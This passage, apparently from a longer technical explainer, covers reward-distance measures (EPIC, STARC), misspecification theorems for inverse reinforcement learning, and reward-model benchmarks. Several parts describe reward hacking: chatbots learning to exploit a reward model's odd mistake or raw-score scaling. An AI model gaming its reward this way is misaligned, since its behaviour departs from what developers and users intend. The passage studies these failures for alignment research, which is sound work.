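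Subtracting one reward from the other and measuring the size of the difference doesn't work, because very different numbers can lead to the same behaviour. Gleave and colleagues' distance, EPIC (equivalent-policy invariant comparison), first removes the differences that don't matter. For a reward that depends only on where a move starts and ends, the adjustment is

adjusted reward = R(s, s′) + γ · (average reward for moves out of s′) − (average reward for moves out of s) − γ · (average reward for all moves)

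This cancels any potential-based shaping. The distance then depends on the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards:

distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

Correlation doesn't depend on scale, so doubling a reward doesn't change the distance. The distance is 0 if the adjusted rewards rise and fall together perfectly and 1 if they are exact opposites.

For example, a robot might be at either a door or a desk and able to stay or move at each step, with a discount factor of γ = 0.5. Reward A gives 1 for moving from the door to the desk. Reward B doubles A and adds shaping with a potential of 4 at the desk. Reward C gives 1 for staying at the door.

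| Move | A | B | C | A adjusted | B adjusted | C adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door to door | 0 | 0 | 1 | −0.375 | −0.75 | 0.625 |
| Door to desk | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0.375 | 0.75 | −0.625 |
| Desk to door | 0 | −4 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Desk to desk | 0 | −2 | 0 | −0.125 | −0.25 | −0.125 |

By straight-line distance, A is 5.4 from B and only 1.4 from C. After the adjustment, B is exactly twice A, so their EPIC distance is 0. The robot learns to go back and forth with either reward. A and C have a correlation of −0.87 and an EPIC distance of 0.97. With C, the robot learns to stay at the door.

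Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) prove in *STARC* that EPIC can give a positive distance to two rewards that rank all policies in the same order in every environment. Unlike EPIC, their STARC (standardised reward comparison) distances ignore how a reward is spread over an action's possible outcomes. If an action has a 10% chance of success, a reward of 10 for success and a reward of 1 for every attempt have the same expected value, so STARC treats them as equal. It adjusts each reward to remove such differences, divides the result by its size, and measures how far apart the two rewards then are.

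A STARC distance is 0 exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order. Skalse and colleagues also prove that a small distance guarantees a small loss, and that a large distance means the loss is large for some pair of policies. They measure the loss relative to the gap between the best and worst policies, so the scale of the rewards doesn't matter.

In a test on 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states, the EPIC distance between rewards had a correlation of 0.778 with the return an agent loses by optimising the wrong reward, compared with 0.856 for the equivalent STARC distance. Unlike EPIC, STARC depends on how one particular environment responds to actions, so EPIC is useful if the agent will later work in a different environment.

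In large environments, researchers have to estimate these distances from samples. Skalse and colleagues estimated STARC distances for a simulated robot arm, on a scale with a maximum of 2. They got 0.90 for two rewards whose true distance was 0, and 1.71 for the reward with every sign reversed. The estimates put five rewards in the expected order, but the 0.90 on its own would have badly misled a researcher about how much the two rewards differed.

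### What a distance or an accuracy score can miss

Some changes that these distances ignore do matter in the systems described earlier. Both distances ignore scale, but multiplying a chatbot's scores by ten has the same effect as weakening its drift penalty tenfold. EPIC also ignores a constant added to every reward, as *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) notes in a summary of its properties. Ignoring the constant is right for tasks that never end, but if episodes can end, the constant can lead an agent to put off reaching its goal. An EPIC distance calculated only from steps within episodes would still be 0. Adding steps after the ending, with a reward of 0, would make the change visible.

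A small distance can also be wrong about places that the sample rarely covers. Gleave and colleagues built a reward to show this in a maze where an agent has to go round a wall to a goal. Their "Mirage" reward matches the true one everywhere except near one spot, where it pays more than the goal does. The spot is on the opposite side of the wall from the agent's start, and away from the usual route to the goal. They measured its distance from the true reward using moves by a random agent, by an expert, and by a mixture of the two, and trained nine agents on each reward:

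| Reward | Distance, random moves | Distance, expert moves | Distance, mixture | Average true return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.19 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.57 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

Mirage looks better than the reward learned from comparisons when the two are evaluated on random or expert moves. But agents trained on Mirage performed very poorly, while agents trained on the learned reward performed almost as well as those trained on the true reward. Only a mixture of expert and random moves, which took the agent round the wall and then let it wander, led it to the spot often enough to reveal the difference.

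Gleave and colleagues do prove that a small EPIC distance limits the loss:

lost return ≤ 16 · K · (typical size of the rewards) · distance / (1 − γ)

K accounts for moves that are more common under the best policies than in the sample. The limit can be too loose to be useful. With K = 10, rewards of size 1, γ = 0.99 and a distance of 0.02, it allows a loss of 320, but two policies can differ by at most 200 if every reward lies between −1 and 1. For Mirage, K would be very large, because agents trained on it seek out a spot that almost never appears in the sample.

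High accuracy on held-out comparisons has the same limitation. Skalse and colleagues point out that accuracy is measured on the test data, while training moves the agent towards behaviour unlike that data. Suppose a reward model makes only one mistake, which is to score one odd kind of answer above everything else. If one answer in 1,000 is of this kind, about 0.2% of random pairs include one, so the reward model is at least 99.8% accurate. A chatbot trained on this reward model without a drift penalty will give the odd answer every time once it discovers it.

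### Theorems about wrong assumptions

Every reward-learning method assumes something about how people behave, and the assumption is never exactly right. Most theory about the effects of these errors concerns inverse reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm infers the reward a person was pursuing from their demonstrations of a task. The usual assumption is Boltzmann rationality, which means that people choose each action with probability proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is the action's value and β measures how reliably they choose higher-value actions.

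Hong and colleagues first prove that, for any task with continuous actions and any set of demonstrations, a person could behave almost exactly as the algorithm assumes but have a true reward far from the inferred one. The squared error in the inferred reward would be more than half the largest possible, however small the difference between the person's actual and assumed behaviour.

In a simplified version of their example, someone repeatedly picks a number between 0 and 1, and the algorithm assumes that they favour numbers near their target. Suppose people whose target is almost 0 are also extremely fond of a tiny interval around 0.9. If the interval is narrow enough, they rarely pick a number in it, and their overall behaviour hardly differs from the assumed pattern. But if the only number in the data comes from that interval, the algorithm will infer a target near 1. Hong and colleagues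 consider such cases unlikely, because someone has to place the odd preference exactly where the data fall.

They then prove that the error stays small under a further condition:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) · average KL between real and assumed behaviour

Here c measures how sharply the demonstrations become less likely as the reward moves away from the one that fits them best. Halving the error in the model of the person halves the limit. The condition, strong log-concavity, roughly means that once raising a reward starts to make an action less likely, raising it further never makes the action more likely. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation task that violates this condition, even though it seems natural.

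Their experiments support the optimistic result. In small mazes and in Lunar Lander, a spacecraft landing game, small errors in the assumed model led to small errors in the reward. They also collected Lunar Lander games from ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching the landing pad. The researchers trained a program to imitate these people, then moved the assumed model step by step from near-perfect play towards the imitation. The inferred position of the pad became steadily more accurate. However, this test used the imitation in place of the real people, so the assumed model could match it exactly, which no model of a real person can do.

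Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, reach a much more pessimistic conclusion. They measure errors in the inferred reward with a STARC distance that runs from 0 to 1. They prove that wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality is tolerable exactly when the person always acts as a Boltzmann-rational agent would with a reward close to the person's own. Getting β wrong is harmless by this standard, because it only rescales the inferred reward. Getting the discount factor wrong by any amount can produce an error of at least 0.5, and so can a slight mistake about how the environment responds to actions.

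The result about the discount factor follows from potential-based shaping. Suppose a person's γ is 0.90 and the algorithm assumes 0.91. Under the assumed γ, adding shaping with a potential of 1,000 in one state explains the person's behaviour equally well. This shaping gives a reward of 910 for entering the state and a penalty of 1,000 for leaving it. At the assumed γ, the penalty discounts to 910 one step earlier, so the two cancel. At the person's γ, it discounts to only 900, so each one-step visit gains 10. With a potential of a million, the same error of 0.01 would produce a gain of 10,000.

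They also prove that no continuous model of behaviour is safe against small changes in what the person does. For example, two people may be nearly indifferent between left and right, with one going left 50.1% of the time and the other 49.9%. Their behaviour is almost identical, but their rewards rank the two options in opposite orders, so the rewards are as far apart as a STARC distance allows. Neither person cares much which way the agent goes, so mistaking one reward for the other is a large error only relative to how much they have at stake.

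The two sets of theorems are compatible because they allow different rewards. Hong and colleagues assume that a single reward fits the data best, and their experiments infer one number, such as the position of the landing pad. An algorithm that can only move the pad cannot add a potential of 1,000 somewhere else. Skalse and Abate allow any reward, and acknowledge that restricting the allowed rewards might avoid some of their results. They object that Hong and colleagues' assumption of a single best reward usually fails, and that straight-line distance between rewards means little. A neural reward model is far less restricted than a movable landing pad, so Skalse and Abate's pessimistic results are the more relevant warning for it, although they show what can happen, not how often.

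### Options the person never considered

An algorithm can also be wrong about which options the person was choosing from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive, flashy packet of peanuts because they didn't notice the cheaper one with more peanuts in it. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will conclude that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

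Freedman and colleagues tested five kinds of mismatch with a simulated person who demonstrated routes through four grids containing lava. The median loss was 0 for every kind, because the robot's best route typically did not change. The average loss was 0.23 or less for four of the kinds, but 2.06 for the fifth, where the largest loss was 24.7. In this fifth kind, the robot and the person each have options that the other lacks, and only the robot has the best option. The person's choice can then be the worst of all the options the robot considers. In one case the person took the better of two poor routes, and the robot inferred that they wanted a long walk through as much lava as possible.

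The researchers drew most of these sets of options at random, so the averages don't predict how often real robots would make such mistakes. They also tested a more realistic bias, in which the person considers only routes that end at the goal. The robot inferred that the person had rejected a route that avoided the lava without reaching the goal, and it again learned a poor reward.

### How far the theory applies to ratings and comparisons

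All three projects tested or analysed demonstrations, so their numbers don't transfer directly to button presses, ratings or comparisons. The idea that transfers best is that an algorithm can be wrong about which options a person was choosing from. In a comparison, the options are the two clips on the screen, which leaves less room for error unless the rater misses something in one of them. The options are easier to get wrong with ratings and presses. If a person never gives less than a 7, they are using a four-point scale, and an algorithm that assumes eleven points will treat their harshest rating as praise. Similarly, if a trainer has forgotten about the punishment key, not pressing it doesn't indicate approval.

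The results about discounting and the environment apply to the regret model of preferences but not to the partial return model. The partial return model uses the undiscounted sum of rewards within a clip, which doesn't depend on γ or on what would have happened next. The regret model makes assumptions about both, because it needs the best return available from each state. An algorithm that uses the regret model could therefore be misled by a rater whose γ differs from the one it assumes, though Skalse and Abate prove nothing about comparisons.

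Hong and colleagues' optimistic condition is easier to nearly meet with comparisons. The logarithm of the Bradley-Terry probability is concave in the difference in scores, so a reward model that is a weighted sum of a few features can come close to meeting the condition if the clips are varied enough, but a neural network isn't guaranteed to. For comparisons, direct tests of preference models, like those with the delivery van, are therefore better evidence than any of these theorems.

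### Benchmarks of reward models

Developers of language models rarely know the true reward and often cannot afford to train a chatbot for every processing choice. They usually test the reward model instead, by checking how often it scores a good answer above a bad one. The evidence is mixed on whether reward models that do better on this test produce better chatbots. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that among the top reward models, higher scores on RewardBench, then the standard benchmark, correlated with worse results after training. But *RM-Bench* (2024) found that reward models that could pick the better answer even when the worse one had the more attractive style produced chatbots that depended less on style.

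*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder version of the original RewardBench. For most of its 1,865 prompts, the reward model must pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing scores 25% instead of 50%. About 70% of the prompts come from real conversations that earlier tests had not used. Reward models scored about 20 points lower than on the original, and the best one in the 2025 results averaged 84.1%.

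One part of the benchmark tests the size of the scores as well as their order. For example, a chatbot asked to name a colour of the rainbow could correctly say "red" or "green". A reward model does well if it scores every right answer above every wrong one, and if the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the gaps among the right ones. The gaps among right answers matter because a chatbot trained with a reward model that scores "red" far above "green" learns to say "red" every time.

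Malik and colleagues found that scores on the new benchmark correlated strongly with results when the reward model picked the best of several finished answers. The scores were helpful but not sufficient for choosing a reward model for PPO training. Results could drop sharply if the reward model and the chatbot came from different model families, so the highest-scoring reward model was not always the best one to train with.

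*R-Align* (2026) suggests that part of the problem is reward models that choose the right answer through faulty reasoning. It studies reward models that write out their reasoning before choosing an answer. On a set of comparisons called HelpSteer3, the correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the chatbots trained with it was only 0.366. A score that also checked the reasoning had a correlation of 0.947 with chatbot quality. The accuracies all lay between about 73% and 76%, a range so narrow that any link would be hard to detect. The result also includes the project's own reward models, so it needs an independent test.

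Accuracy benchmarks can't detect a processing choice that leaves the order of answers unchanged. PAR, for instance, gets the same accuracy as the raw scores because it ranks every pair of answers the same way. Yet in Fu and colleagues' main experiment, training on raw scores led to reward hacking, while training with PAR did not. A designer can use accuracy to compare ways of fitting a reward model, but has to train a chatbot to compare ways of rescaling the reward model's scores.

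### Rewording the inputs

Another test, which needs no new human judgements, is to reword two answers without changing their meaning and check that the reward model still prefers the same one. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) applied 28 changes to the prompts and answers in RewardBench. Some were paraphrases or typing errors, and others were more artificial, such as adding ten quotation marks on each side of the text. They changed the good and bad answers in the same way wherever possible, so that any loss of style would affect both.

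In RewardBench's mathematics problems, the final answer was always in a box in the right solution and under a heading in the wrong one. One of Wu and colleagues' 28 changes swapped the two formats, and the accuracy of one reward model fell from over 95% to 73%. The model had apparently learned to reward the box as well as correct mathematics. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), which reproduces the 28 changes for its own tests, also reports large drops after minor edits.

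Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model with an added penalty for giving a text and its paraphrase different scores. The table compares its accuracy with that of an ordinary reward model:

| Type of prompt | Ordinary: original | Ordinary: changed | With penalty: original | With penalty: changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
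| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

The penalty made every drop in accuracy smaller, including drops from kinds of changes not seen in training. It also lowered accuracy on the original texts, so someone choosing by the original benchmark alone would have picked the ordinary model in all four categories. On safety prompts, the ordinary model remained better even after the changes. When the researchers used both reward models to align language models, the outputs obtained with the penalised one won up to 59% of comparisons.
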